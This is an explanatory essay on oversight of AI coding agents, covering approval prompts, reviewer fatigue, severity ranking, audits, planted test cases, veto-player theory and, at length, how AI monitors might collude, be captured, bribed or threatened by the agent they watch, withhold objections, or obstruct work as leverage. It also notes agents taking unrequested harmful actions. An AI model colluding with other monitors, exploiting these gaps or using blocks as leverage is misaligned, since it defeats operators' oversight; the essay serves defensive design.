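Testers caught little that auto mode missed. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. If either could have blocked a command, together they would have stopped 943 (89.6 percent), about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone.

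Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the experiment in August 2026 to support making auto mode the default. The setting also made careless approval more likely, because the testers were not working on their own code, would have lost nothing if a file were destroyed, and each met only one dangerous command. The 89 percent is hard to interpret without a false-block rate, since a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100. The fall from 17 to 5 percent may partly reflect who was still being prompted after 50 approvals, since people who click quickly get through more prompts. Still, these weaknesses could not easily account for a gap of 75 percentage points.

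Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect different users or work.

The 97 percent approval rate for permission prompts is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer who refused every harmful action and nothing else would approve 99.99 percent. Most of the 3 percent that users reject are probably harmless actions they didn't want. Approval also doesn't show that users trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving.

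Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents, thirteen times the rate for single prompts. The gap suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't show that they are thirteen times better at spotting harm in them, since a user may reject a plan because they dislike the approach. A plan also lets the reader see what a command is for, whereas *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. But a reviewer who approves a sound plan has not checked each command that the agent later runs.

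*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. A command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the code they review.

Better information helps reviewers but slows them down. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Some were unsafe because of an earlier step. For example, an agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor after filling it with raw invoice data that the user wanted to keep private.

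| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's restrictions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The further gain from stating the combined effect could be due to chance. Reviewers took about twice as long with the fullest display as with the short description. That difference matters a lot for 2,980 flags but very little for 39, which would take about 22 minutes to review with the fullest display. If these rates held for the quorum's queue, a reviewer would stop about four of the nine harmful actions with the short description and nearly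 seven with the fullest display.

The volunteers caught 45 percent of unsafe requests with the plainest prompt, more than three times the testers' rate. The studies differ in many ways, but the volunteers probably did better partly because half of the requests they saw were unsafe. People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. When six of them later read just those 100 cases in one session, they missed 12 percent. The second reading took place in a laboratory, so rarity may not be the only cause.

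Cancer normally appears in about 0.3 percent of screening mammograms, and almost exactly the same share of actions in the any-monitor queue are harmful. In the quorum's queue, 23 percent are harmful. A shorter queue may therefore help reviewers by giving them more time for each flag and a reason to expect that some flags are real.

### When more review makes things worse

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a floor of 20 percent. With 125 mostly difficult actions and a capacity of 50 reviews, escalating every action let through 39 percent of the dangerous ones, while escalating 72 percent of actions let through 22 percent. This result depends on the assumed fatigue curve, which Turan did not fit to real people. Anthropic's testers also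 started far below perfect reliability. If the curve holds, reviewing 300 random flags from the any-monitor queue would find about 0.4 harmful actions a day instead of one, whereas the quorum's 39 flags would all fall within the reviewer's capacity.

Reviewers who make mistakes can do direct damage when flags block by default, because approving a harmful action undoes a correct block. Let p be the chance that a flagged action is harmful, h the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops and g the share of harmless ones that the reviewer approves. H and F are again the costs of a harmful action that runs and of a false block. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, reviewing an action that would otherwise run is worth

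p × h × H − (1 − p) × (1 − g) × F

and reviewing one that would otherwise stay blocked is worth

(1 − p) × g × F − p × (1 − h) × H

With the short description in the volunteers' study, h was 0.45 and g was 0.917. When two monitors object to an action, p is 0.114, and the second expression is positive only if a harmful action is less than about 13 times as bad as a false block. When only one monitor objects, the limit is about 5,100 times. At this base rate, a third monitor is justified only if a harmful action is more than 3,063 times as bad as a false block. An operator who believes harm is that bad should therefore not let such a reviewer release anything that two monitors have blocked. A reviewer who knows that two monitors objected might be more careful than the volunteers were, which would raise the limit.

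### Doctors and drug alerts

Hospitals have decades of experience with warnings that people can dismiss. When a doctor orders a drug, software may warn about an allergy, a dose or an interaction with another drug. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46.2 and 96.2 percent of alerts. For drug interactions alone, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reports an average override rate of 79.8 percent.

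An override can be correct, since the doctor often knows that the patient has taken the drug safely before. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, expert judges considered from 29.4 to 100 percent of overrides appropriate. But all five studies that looked at harm found more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides. A high override rate can result from poor alerts, inattentive doctors or both, just as a 97 percent approval rate can.

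It's less clear whether sending fewer alerts restores attention. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports that 55 percent of surveyed doctors admitted dismissing alerts without reading them. Removing about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month did not significantly change what doctors prescribed, so those alerts had apparently done little good. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) found an average override rate of 90 percent across 16 studies, and rates stayed high even where hospitals had cut alerts substantially. If the remaining alerts are mostly wrong, doctors have good reason to keep overriding them. The quorum in the example both shortens the queue and raises the share of correct flags from 0.3 to 23 percent, and the higher share may matter more than the shorter queue.

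### Ranking by severity

Human review should go to the flagged actions where it prevents the most harm, which depends on how likely an action is to be harmful and how bad the harm would be. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested 16 language models on judging severity from 1 to 10. The models graded 2,904 recorded coding sessions into which Apollo had inserted failures such as leaked passwords and unauthorised deletions.

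Operators can use these scores to send reviewers the 50 highest-scoring sessions, which requires only that the judge rank sessions correctly, or every session above a fixed score, which requires the scores themselves to be accurate. Apollo's judges were better suited to ranking. The best had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference scores, where 1 would mean the same order, but judges used the scale very differently. In one session, an agent saved a website token that is public by design. The reference score was 2, while the judges' scores ranged from 1 to 8. With a threshold of 7, the choice of judge would have determined whether this harmless session reached a reviewer.

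Ranking also keeps the workload fixed. The drawback is that reviewers get the worst 50 sessions whether nothing went wrong that day or hundreds of things did. Ranking can't reveal harm that the judge underrates, either. When an agent asked to fix a bug also ran a full production pipeline, one judge scored the session 2 because the run had gone well, while the reference score was 8. Averaging scores from different companies' models reduced such errors. The reference scores also came from language models, but those models were given the failure Apollo had inserted, and their scores matched the judgement of Apollo's staff in 99 of 100 cases checked by hand.

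### Auditing what passed and what was blocked

Only reviews of actions that no monitor flagged can find harm that every monitor missed. Random audits detect common problems well. If a new kind of harm made up 1 percent of the passed actions, 300 random reviews a day would find about three cases daily. But random audits are nearly useless for measuring rare misses. Under the any-monitor rule, about 97,020 actions pass each day and 0.08 of them are harmful, so using all 300 reviews on random audits would uncover one miss every eleven years. After a full year of finding none, the operator could be 95 percent confident only that fewer than 2.7 harmful actions a day were getting through, which is more than 30 times the true number.

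Operators can find more misses by concentrating audits where they expect misses to be most common. Suppose irreversible actions made up 1 percent of the actions that passed the monitors but half of the misses. Auditing 300 irreversible actions a day would then find a miss about every 80 days. The operator would still need a few random audits of the other actions, in case that expectation is wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises operators to sample both flagged and unflagged cases and to compare human verdicts with the monitors' decisions separately for each level of risk.

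A reviewer can estimate the combined miss rate, the share of harmful actions that all three monitors miss, from fewer reviews by comparing how many harmful actions drew exactly two objections with how many drew three. If the monitors are equally good, err independently and each miss a share m, the first number divided by the second is 3m/(1 − m). In the example, the reviewer finds 3.84 harmful actions a day with two objections and 5.12 with three, a ratio of 0.75. That gives m = 0.2 and a combined miss rate of 0.8 percent, from 39 reviews a day. Correlated misses make this estimate too low. In the earlier case where half of the harmful actions are harder for every monitor, the estimate is 0.3 percent, but the true rate is 2.1 percent.

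False blocks are much easier to measure. When harm is this rare, the share of actions that monitors flag (2.98 percent here) is almost the same as the false-block rate (2.97 percent), so auditing blocked actions is useful mainly for finding out why false blocks occur. If one badly written rule causes a tenth of them, about 30 of 300 randomly chosen blocks will be due to that rule, and correcting it will release nearly 300 harmless actions every day. Reviewing 300 blocked actions releases about as many, but only once. These audits can't detect misses, and they don't show what work an agent gave up after a denial.

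The auditor's verdict may also be debatable. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in three roles. It called 45 safe as a cautious reviewer and 87 as a pragmatic one. Human reviewers may differ less or more than this. An operator can have two people judge some of the same cases to find out how much of a measured error rate comes from disagreement between reviewers.

### Planting known cases

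An operator can also plant harmful actions, disabled so that they can't do damage, and count how many the monitors and reviewers catch. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends putting such cases into the approval queue. Ten a day would use 3 percent of the example's budget. If a reviewer catches half of them, the operator would know that rate to within about 6 percentage points after a month, far sooner than from real incidents. The result applies only to the kinds of harm that someone thought to plant.

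Planted cases may also keep reviewers alert. Airports insert fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage to train and test their screeners. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searching for a rare letter among similar ones found it more often when the experiment included extra cases with known targets. When there were two possible targets, the extra cases mainly improved detection of the one they included more often. In mammography, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

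Feedback can also affect reviewers' decisions. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people grew reluctant to report rare targets when they received feedback on every case, but much less so without feedback. Being told repeatedly that no target was present may have led them to expect none. An operator might avoid this effect by telling reviewers the outcome of the planted cases without confirming every routine approval, though nobody has tested this with agents' actions.

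## What happens if monitors collude or rely on one another?

Planted cases measure how well monitors detect harm when they have no reason to keep quiet about it. A monitor may have a reason to keep quiet if it gains from letting an action through, or if its reward depends on the monitors' combined performance. Its measured error rate may then be a poor predictor of how it will treat a real case.

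### Four reasons why nobody objects

When a harmful action gets past every monitor, the log looks the same whatever the cause.

| Cause | Do the monitors recognise the harm? | Why they stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Shared blind spot | No | They lack the same information or learned the same mistake |
| Tacit coordination | Yes | Each expects the others to stay silent, though they have exchanged nothing |
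| Explicit agreement | Yes | They have exchanged promises or benefits |
| Capture | Usually | The agent they judge influences them through benefits, threats or a shared aim |

Monitors that share a blind spot can miss the same harm without colluding. A larger reward for catching harm can break an agreement between monitors, but it does little for a monitor that can't detect the harm. An agent can also capture monitors that have no contact with each other by influencing them one at a time.

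### How many monitors have to take part?

Under the any-monitor rule, colluding monitors can let a harmful action through only if they include every monitor able to detect the harm. If it takes k objections out of n to block an action, any n − k + 1 monitors can let it through by staying silent. With three monitors, this takes all three under the any-monitor rule, two under a two-of-three quorum, and one if all three must object. In a two-stage cascade, either stage alone can let the action through.

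One honest monitor can block a harmful action that the others allow, but only if it is competent enough to recognize the harm. The three example monitors each normally miss 20 percent of harmful actions. The table shows what happens when some of them never object to harm.

| Monitors colluding | Misses, any of three | Misses, two of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 10.4% |
| One | 4% | 36% |
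| Two | 20% | 100% |
| Three | 100% | 100% |

Two colluders raise the miss rate 25-fold under the any-monitor rule, but the remaining monitor still stops four harmful actions out of five.

The protection is weaker if monitors see different evidence. Suppose each of three monitors has an independent 5 percent chance of being corrupt. The chance that every monitor able to see a given harm is corrupt is 1 in 8,000 if all three can see it, but 1 in 20 if only one can. In Ferrando's test, four of the six unsafe requests drew an objection from only one of the two monitors, so corrupting that monitor would have been enough to get the request through. In the branch-deletion example, only the language model compares the command with what the user asked for. If that model is corrupt and the branch is unprotected, the server rule doesn't help.

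Using monitors from the same developer also weakens the protection they provide together. If there is a 1 percent chance that something in the developer's training makes all three monitors fail to block a harmful action, the chance that none of them blocks it rises from 1 in 8,000 to about 1 in 100. A fourth monitor from the same developer would barely reduce that chance. Using one from another company should help, though models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

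The possibility of collusion is a reason to keep some monitors that look redundant. Gosmar and Dahl's text-matching rules caught no attacks that Gemma 4 missed, and they added false alarms. But if Gemma had flagged none of the attacks, the rules would still have caught 26 percent of them. Fixed rules cannot collude, although someone with the right permissions can change them.

### Making honesty worth more than silence

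Economists have studied the capture of supervisors since Tirole's 1986 model of a three-level organisation. A principal, such as a firm's owner, hires a supervisor to report on an agent. The agent is sometimes highly productive and wants to hide this so that it can earn the same pay with less effort. The supervisor sometimes finds proof, which it can hide but not forge. The agent will bribe the supervisor to hide the proof, paying up to the amount it would lose if the proof were reported. To prevent this, the principal must make reporting the proof worth at least as much to the supervisor as the bribe.

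The any-monitor rule makes collusion more expensive for the agent, which has to bribe every monitor that sees the harm. Suppose a harmful action is worth 90 to the agent. A single monitor must earn at least 90 for a correct objection, or the agent can outbid the operator. With three monitors that all see the harm, a reward of just over 30 each is enough, because the bribes would total more than 90. If two of the three monitors had to object to block the action, the agent would need to bribe only two, so each reward would have to exceed 45.

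A language model has no use for money, but its developer can reward correct objections during training. This protects the operator only if the trained model still objects correctly when it has an incentive not to. Unlike Tirole's supervisor, who can't forge proof, an AI monitor can object without any. Rewarding every objection would therefore produce false blocks, so the operator has to confirm objections before rewarding them.

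An agent can also pay the supervisor in advance not to monitor, a form of collusion that Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) added to Tirole's model in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*. They found that the principal can ignore such deals if supervision costs little and is likely to produce information. Automated monitors usually cost little to run. A log can confirm that a monitor ran, but not that it judged the action carefully.

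Adding a second monitor to watch the first is less effective than having both watch the agent. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, analysed a chain in which each guardian monitors the one before and cares only about material gain. Monitoring is impossible in this chain if any two neighbours can make a deal to avoid a punishment and if rewards and punishments have an upper limit. The any-monitor rule avoids such a chain as long as every monitor judges the agent's action directly, but an operator recreates it by having one monitor review only another's reports.

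Agents can threaten monitors instead of bribing them. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models a principal who relies on a monitor's complaints to decide when to act against an agent. If the principal acts whenever the monitor complains, the agent can infer the complaint from the action and can therefore threaten to retaliate. In the model, the principal does better by responding less predictably. The any-monitor rule is as predictable as possible, since every objection leads to a block. With several monitors, though, the operator can give the reason for a block without naming the monitor that objected, although a specific reason may reveal the source. An AI agent can retaliate only if it has some power over its monitors, for example because it maintains their software or its feedback counts in their evaluation, and the operator can remove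 that power.

### Arranging violations to test the monitor

Paying a monitor for confirmed objections doesn't give it a reason to look carefully at the thousands of harmless actions in between. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) offers a contract for this problem. The 2010 draft introduces the problem through Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to check each night whether the money in the till matches the bills. If Ann pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting a match, Bob can make that report without counting. A flat wage gives him no reason to count either.

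To solve this, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the others only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage.

Suppose counting takes Bob effort worth 1, and Ann arranges a mismatch on a share s of nights. In Rahman's scheme, she would pay him 1/s for correctly reporting a mismatch and 1/(1 − s) for correctly reporting none. If s is 1 percent, the payments are 100 and about 1.01. Without counting, Bob earns 1 on average whether he always reports a mismatch or never does. If he counts, he earns 2 on average, or 1 after subtracting the effort, so he does equally well either way. If Ann pays 10 percent more, he is better off counting, because he then nets 1.2 rather than the 1.1 he would earn without counting.

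An AI monitor could be tested with planted harmful actions and given a much larger reward for catching one than for correctly passing a harmless action. Companies already do something similar with human workers. Rahman mentions Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, where workers check some images whose quality is already known.

Under Ann's deal, Bob loses his wage if he correctly reports that a waiter stole on a night when Ann took nothing. Rahman's formal model avoids this problem because the workers' own pay gives them a reason to follow instructions, so an honest report matches what the principal arranged. An operator can't assume that AI agents will follow instructions, so before penalising an objection to an action that nobody planted, the operator has to find out whether the objection was correct.

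Rahman also addresses the worry that every monitor needs another monitor. A shortcut that never changes a monitor's reports works as well as careful monitoring, so the principal doesn't need to prevent it. If the shortcut would change reports in some situation, the principal can occasionally create that situation to make the shortcut unprofitable. This works in theory if the principal can offer large enough rewards.

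The contract fails against collusion, as Rahman acknowledges. In a second example, the principal usually asks a worker called Friday to work but occasionally asks him to shirk, and a monitor called Robinson must report which it was. If Friday tells Robinson the instruction, neither has to make any effort. Rahman describes payments that remove Friday's reason to tell Robinson the truth, but Robinson could still buy the information. Ann's version is safer because only she knows about the missing money. For the same reason, an operator should plant harmful actions without involving the agent.

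Rewards can also make agreements between monitors unstable. Rahman cites the US Department of Justice's leniency programme, which gives immunity to the first firm in a cartel to come forward, and New York police investigators who had honest officers join corruption rings. These informants were few, but nobody knew who they were, which may have deterred others. An informant among the monitors is more effective under the any-monitor rule, because its objection also blocks the action.

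### Can differences between monitors prevent collusion?

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that operators can get reliable answers from AI systems they don't trust by arranging them so that collusion fails. The argument, reprinted in the later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, was written for systems that answer questions and may be far more capable than humans. Collusion is harder when there are many different systems with opposed tasks and limited communication, when each decision is a one-off, when the systems can't observe each other's actions, and when one defector can ruin the plan.

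The any-monitor rule meets the last of these conditions because a single objection blocks the action. Drexler adds that operators have ordinary reasons to create most of the others. They use different critics to find different faults, and they limit connections between components to keep a system manageable.

Critics of this argument doubt that different aims are enough to prevent collusion. The post *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that advanced AIs assigned to supervise each other could ally even with no loyalty to one another. Suppose two systems want incompatible things, but if they acted together against their operators, each would get what it wants half the time. Each will prefer that to honest work if honest work gives it less than half of what it wants. Only directly opposed aims, where any gain for one is an equal loss for the other,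 would rule out every such bargain, and developers can't set a model's aims that precisely.

Drexler's conditions don't require the systems to be enemies, however. A monitor that would gain from a successful plot will join only if it expects all the others to join and can't gain more by exposing the plot. Doubt about either can be enough to deter it. If each of ten monitors has an independent 90 percent chance of joining, the chance that all ten join is about 35 percent. This calculation doesn't apply to copies of one model, because copies given similar information tend to make the same choice even without communicating, so an operator should count them as one monitor when estimating the risk of collusion.

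Coding agents also fail to meet Drexler's condition that systems are fixed and answer each question without remembering earlier ones, since an agent may take hundreds of actions under the same monitors. If those monitors can see each other's past verdicts, each can learn what to expect from the rest. An operator can withhold the verdicts, but a monitor that looks for harm spread over many steps still needs the history of the agent's actions. Drexler's case rests on elementary game theory and comparison with human organisations, so it is more useful for designing a system than for estimating how often AI monitors would collude.

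### When silence is evidence

Monitors that rely on one another can let a harmful action run even if none of them wants to. A jury that must be unanimous to convict resembles the any-monitor rule, because one juror can prevent a conviction. Convicting an innocent person corresponds to letting a harmful action run. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed in *Convicting the Innocent* that requiring unanimity can increase wrongful convictions if jurors think strategically.

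When a conviction must be unanimous, a juror's vote to acquit changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who knows this can reason that, in that case, everyone else saw evidence of guilt, which may outweigh the juror's own doubts. Likewise, a monitor's objection changes the outcome only when every other monitor is silent, and their silence is evidence that the action is safe.

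For the three example monitors, with one harmful action in 1,000, the evidence works out as follows.

1. A monitor flags 80 percent of harmful actions and 1 percent of harmless ones, so its flag multiplies the odds of harm by 80. Taken alone, it raises the chance of harm to 7.4 percent.
2. The other two are both silent on 0.2² = 4 percent of harmful actions and 0.99² = 98.01 percent of harmless ones. Their silence divides the odds by 98.01/4, or about 24.5.
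3. Together, the flag and the silence multiply the odds by only 3.3, which gives a chance of harm of 0.33 percent.

A monitor working alone should object if a miss is more than 12.5 times as bad as a false block. If two other monitors are present and neither has objected, that threshold rises to 306 times. Between those values, a monitor rewarded for the group's result does better by withholding its objection.

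For one monitor, this can be the right choice. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false block and the other two object whenever they see something wrong, the third monitor's silence lowers the total cost of errors. But if all three reason in this way and never object, every harmful action runs. The outcome lies in between. As monitors withhold objections, silence becomes weaker evidence of safety, until objecting and staying silent are equally good. If each of n monitors acts on a share q of its flags, that point is where

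π × 0.8 × (1 − 0.8q)ⁿ⁻¹ × H = (1 − π) × 0.01 × (1 − 0.01q)ⁿ⁻¹ × F

The left side is the expected harm that one more objection prevents, and the right side is the expected harm from the false blocks it adds. The table shows the solution when a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false block. With three monitors, objecting is always better, so they act on every flag.

| Monitors | Share of flags they act on | Combined misses | Combined false blocks |
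|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 0.8% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 96% | 0.28% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 49% | 0.73% | 4.8% |

Ten monitors do worse than four on both counts. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found the same pattern in juries. Requiring a unanimous verdict can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals common, and a larger jury can be more likely to convict an innocent person.

The same ratio, 306, is also the threshold above which Sah and Stiglitz's condition favours the any-monitor rule over a two-of-three quorum. Monitors that weigh errors as the operator does will therefore hold back from blocking only where the operator should have chosen a quorum anyway. The danger is a monitor whose training penalises false blocks more heavily than the operator would, or an operator who keeps adding monitors without checking whether lone objections are still worth acting on.

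Silence from the other monitors is weaker evidence if they can't detect the danger. The server rule's silence is no evidence that the user authorised a deletion, so the language model shouldn't discount its own flag because of it. If the other two monitors always give the same verdict, their silence counts as one piece of evidence and divides the odds by about 5 instead of 24.5.

A classifier that scores one action at a time doesn't reason about the other monitors, but training can still make it rely on them. If a developer trains it on the group's result, its objections affect its reward only when the other monitors don't object. Most objections in those cases are false, so training will push it to object less often. Training will also reward careful examination less, because the other two monitors miss only 4 percent of harmful actions, and the classifier's scrutiny makes a difference only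 in those cases.

### Separate rewards or shared evidence?

The simplest remedy is to reward each monitor for judging correctly, whether or not its verdict changed the outcome. A monitor then gets the same reward for catching a harmful action whether it was alone or others caught it too. To score the verdicts, the operator needs cases with known answers, which planted actions and audits can supply. Rewarding monitors for agreeing with the majority would make the problem worse, because a lone objector would lose reward even when it was right.

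*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) answers Feddersen and Pesendorfer by adding two features of real trials, mistrials and discussion before the vote. If a jury can't agree, the court may try the case again, so a lone vote to acquit doesn't decide the case. Coughlan shows that, under fairly general conditions, with either feature jurors can do no better than vote according to their own view of the evidence, and that unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other voting rule.

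Escalation is the closest counterpart to a mistrial. If one monitor's flag triggers a review that is a twentieth as bad as a false block, and the reviewer decides correctly, the ratio at which objecting becomes worthwhile falls from 306 to about 15.

Monitors that share evidence before deciding can each consider what the others saw. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false block, the three example monitors would let an action run after one flag and block it after two, as a two-of-three quorum would. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, they would block after one flag. Any monitor could still block alone, but would do so only when the combined evidence justified it.

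Sharing evidence works best if monitors weigh errors in the same way. Otherwise, a monitor that gives more weight to preventing harm has a reason to overstate its evidence. Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement (2013), in *Consistency and Communication in Committees*, note that Coughlan proved full sharing impossible in the standard jury model when members weigh errors differently, but find that it is often possible if the model also represents how consistent the evidence is. In Chen (2002), *Judging the Jury Vote*, Feddersen says that requiring unanimity doesn't seem to encourage discussion as well as some people have thought.

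Sharing evidence also conflicts with Drexler's advice to limit communication, because a channel that lets monitors exchange evidence also lets a corrupt monitor mislead the others. The operator can instead have each monitor send its score to ordinary software that combines the scores, so that no monitor reads another's output. But if low scores from two monitors can cancel a high score from the third, two colluding monitors can again let a harmful action through. An operator who fears collusion more than false blocks should let a sufficiently high score from any one monitor stop the action.

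### One monitor that stops all work

The any-monitor rule makes collusion difficult, but it lets a single monitor stop all work by objecting to everything. Adding monitors makes this more likely. If each monitor has an independent 1 percent chance per month of a fault that makes it object to everything, three monitors will stop the agent in about 3 percent of months and ten in nearly 10 percent. If two of three monitors had to object to block an action, one faulty monitor could not stop the agent alone, but either of the other two could then block any action.

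A monitor that blocks everything is easy to notice, but selective obstruction is harder to prove because most lone objections are false even when the monitor is working properly. At 100,000 actions a day, each example monitor is the only one to object to about 980 harmless actions, and that number varies by chance by about 30 from day to day. Fifty extra objections a day wouldn't stand out on any one day, though the excess would be clear within a month. If all fifty were against one team's software releases, they could stop that team's work well before then. The operator would detect the excess sooner by comparing each monitor's objections across types of work.

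A hostile monitor could also use its power to block actions as leverage, stopping harmless work until it gets something it wants. Penalising false objections discourages this in a monitor that responds to rewards, but doesn't help with a broken one. To reduce the disruption a broken monitor can cause, an operator can limit what each monitor may block. For example, a monitor installed to protect production databases doesn't need to be able to block changes to a web page. The operator can also investigate when a monitor raises an unusual number of objections. Automatically ignoring the monitor at that point would be dangerous, because a real series of harmful actions would also produce many objections.

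Escalating actions instead of blocking them doesn't solve the problem if reviewers are scarce. Suppose flags only queue actions for review, and one of three monitors flags all 100,000 actions in a day. If reviewers choose 300 at random, each harmful action has a 0.3 percent chance of review, and nearly all harmful actions run. The faulty monitor has then done as much damage as if all three had colluded. Giving each monitor an equal share of the reviews prevents this, because the faulty one can use up only its own 100 and leaves 200 for actions the others flag.

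## Why do systems with many vetoes tend to leave things as they are?

One broken or hostile monitor can stop an agent's work, but a system with many vetoes can also fail to change anything when everyone uses their veto sensibly. Political scientists have studied this in governments, where several parties or chambers often must agree before a law can change.

### When everyone must prefer the change

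In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) defines a veto player as a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. The US House, Senate and president are veto players, and so is each party in a typical coalition government. A change passes only if every veto player prefers it to the status quo.

Suppose a company keeps its server logs for 30 days, and four departments must all approve any change to that period. Each department has an ideal period and prefers whichever option is closer to it. Finance's ideal is 20 days, so it would approve any period from 11 to 29 days but veto a cut to 9. The table adds the departments one at a time.

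| Department added | Its ideal | Periods it prefers to 30 days | Periods that all so far prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 10 days | 0 to 29 | 0 to 29 |
| Finance | 20 days | 11 to 29 | 11 to 29 |
| Support | 25 days | 21 to 29 | 21 to 29 |
| Security | 60 days | 31 to 89 | none |

Political scientists call the set in the last column the winset. It shrinks as departments join, and it becomes empty when Security joins, because Security wants to keep logs for longer than the current 30 days and the others want a shorter period. The company therefore stays at 30 days, even though no department considers that ideal.

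If Privacy and Support already have vetoes, giving one to Finance makes no difference, because its ideal period lies between theirs. A department prefers a new period if its ideal is on the new period's side of the midpoint between new and old. If the ideals of Privacy and Support are both on that side, so is any ideal between them. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, calls a veto player like Finance "absorbed" and proves that the rule also holds when a policy has several dimensions. Ten more departments with ideals between 10 and 25 days would therefore not make change any harder, but Security alone makes it impossible.

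The number of approvals needed matters too. In *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity*, a chapter of *Changing the Rules*, Tsebelis places seven legislators at positions 1 to 7 on a line and works out which existing provisions they can't amend. The last row of the table below extends the example to unanimity, which corresponds to letting any one monitor block an action.

| Approvals needed | Objections that block | Provisions that can't change |
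|---|---|---|
| 5 of 7 | 3 | those from 3 to 5 |
| 6 of 7 | 2 | those from 2 to 6 |
| 7 of 7 | 1 | those from 1 to 7 |

Tsebelis then moves five of the seven legislators to the right, some of them a long way. If five approvals are enough, the legislature can amend a small range of provisions. If six are needed, it can't amend anything it couldn't amend before, because legislator 2 has not moved.

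In the European Union, for example, governments used to decide by unanimity in the Council of Ministers, so each one was a veto player. The Single European Act of 1987 let a qualified majority decide many questions. According to Tsebelis, hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and the single market was complete within five years.

None of this makes stability good or bad. Tsebelis points out that whether people like rules that protect the status quo will depend on whether they like the status quo itself.

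Broader evidence supports the theory only for some types of government. *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017) examined about 5,600 reforms in 13 countries over 20 years. Across all types of government, it found no support for the prediction that coalitions whose parties have more distant views pass fewer reforms. The prediction did hold for coalitions with just enough parties for a majority, where a reform needs the consent of every coalition party and no one else. Minority governments also need votes from outside, and coalitions with more parties than they need for a majority can pass a reform without one of them.

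An any-monitor rule resembles the coalitions for which the theory worked, since an action needs every monitor's consent and nothing more. But Angelova and colleagues found more reforms when the economy was doing badly and when a government's views were further from existing policy, so how much a system changes depends on the pressure for change as well as on the vetoes.

### A committee that refuses to trade either way

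A group whose members all hold vetoes can make choices that would look odd coming from a single decision-maker. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a two-member committee that swaps one pizza for another only if both members agree. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. The committee refuses to swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one, but it would accept a pizza with both toppings in place of either.

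The committee has incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. An indifferent committee would switch for any small bonus, such as a free drink. This committee would still refuse if the member who stood to lose a topping valued the topping more than the drink. Giving each pizza a single score cannot capture such preferences.

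Nobody can exploit the committee for refusing in both directions, though this may look irrational. Someone with circular preferences, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, might pay a little for each swap and end up with the original item and less money. That can't happen to Wentworth's committee, because every swap it accepts leaves each member at least as well off. Wentworth also argues that if someone has a finite number of options and no circular preferences, some committee of this kind would make the same choices.

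Economists had already connected incomplete preferences with keeping the status quo. In *Knightian Decision Theory*, Bewley proposed a theory in which people leave the status quo only for something they prefer to it. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, argued that people with incomplete but unchanging preferences may be acting in their own interest when they hold on to what they have.

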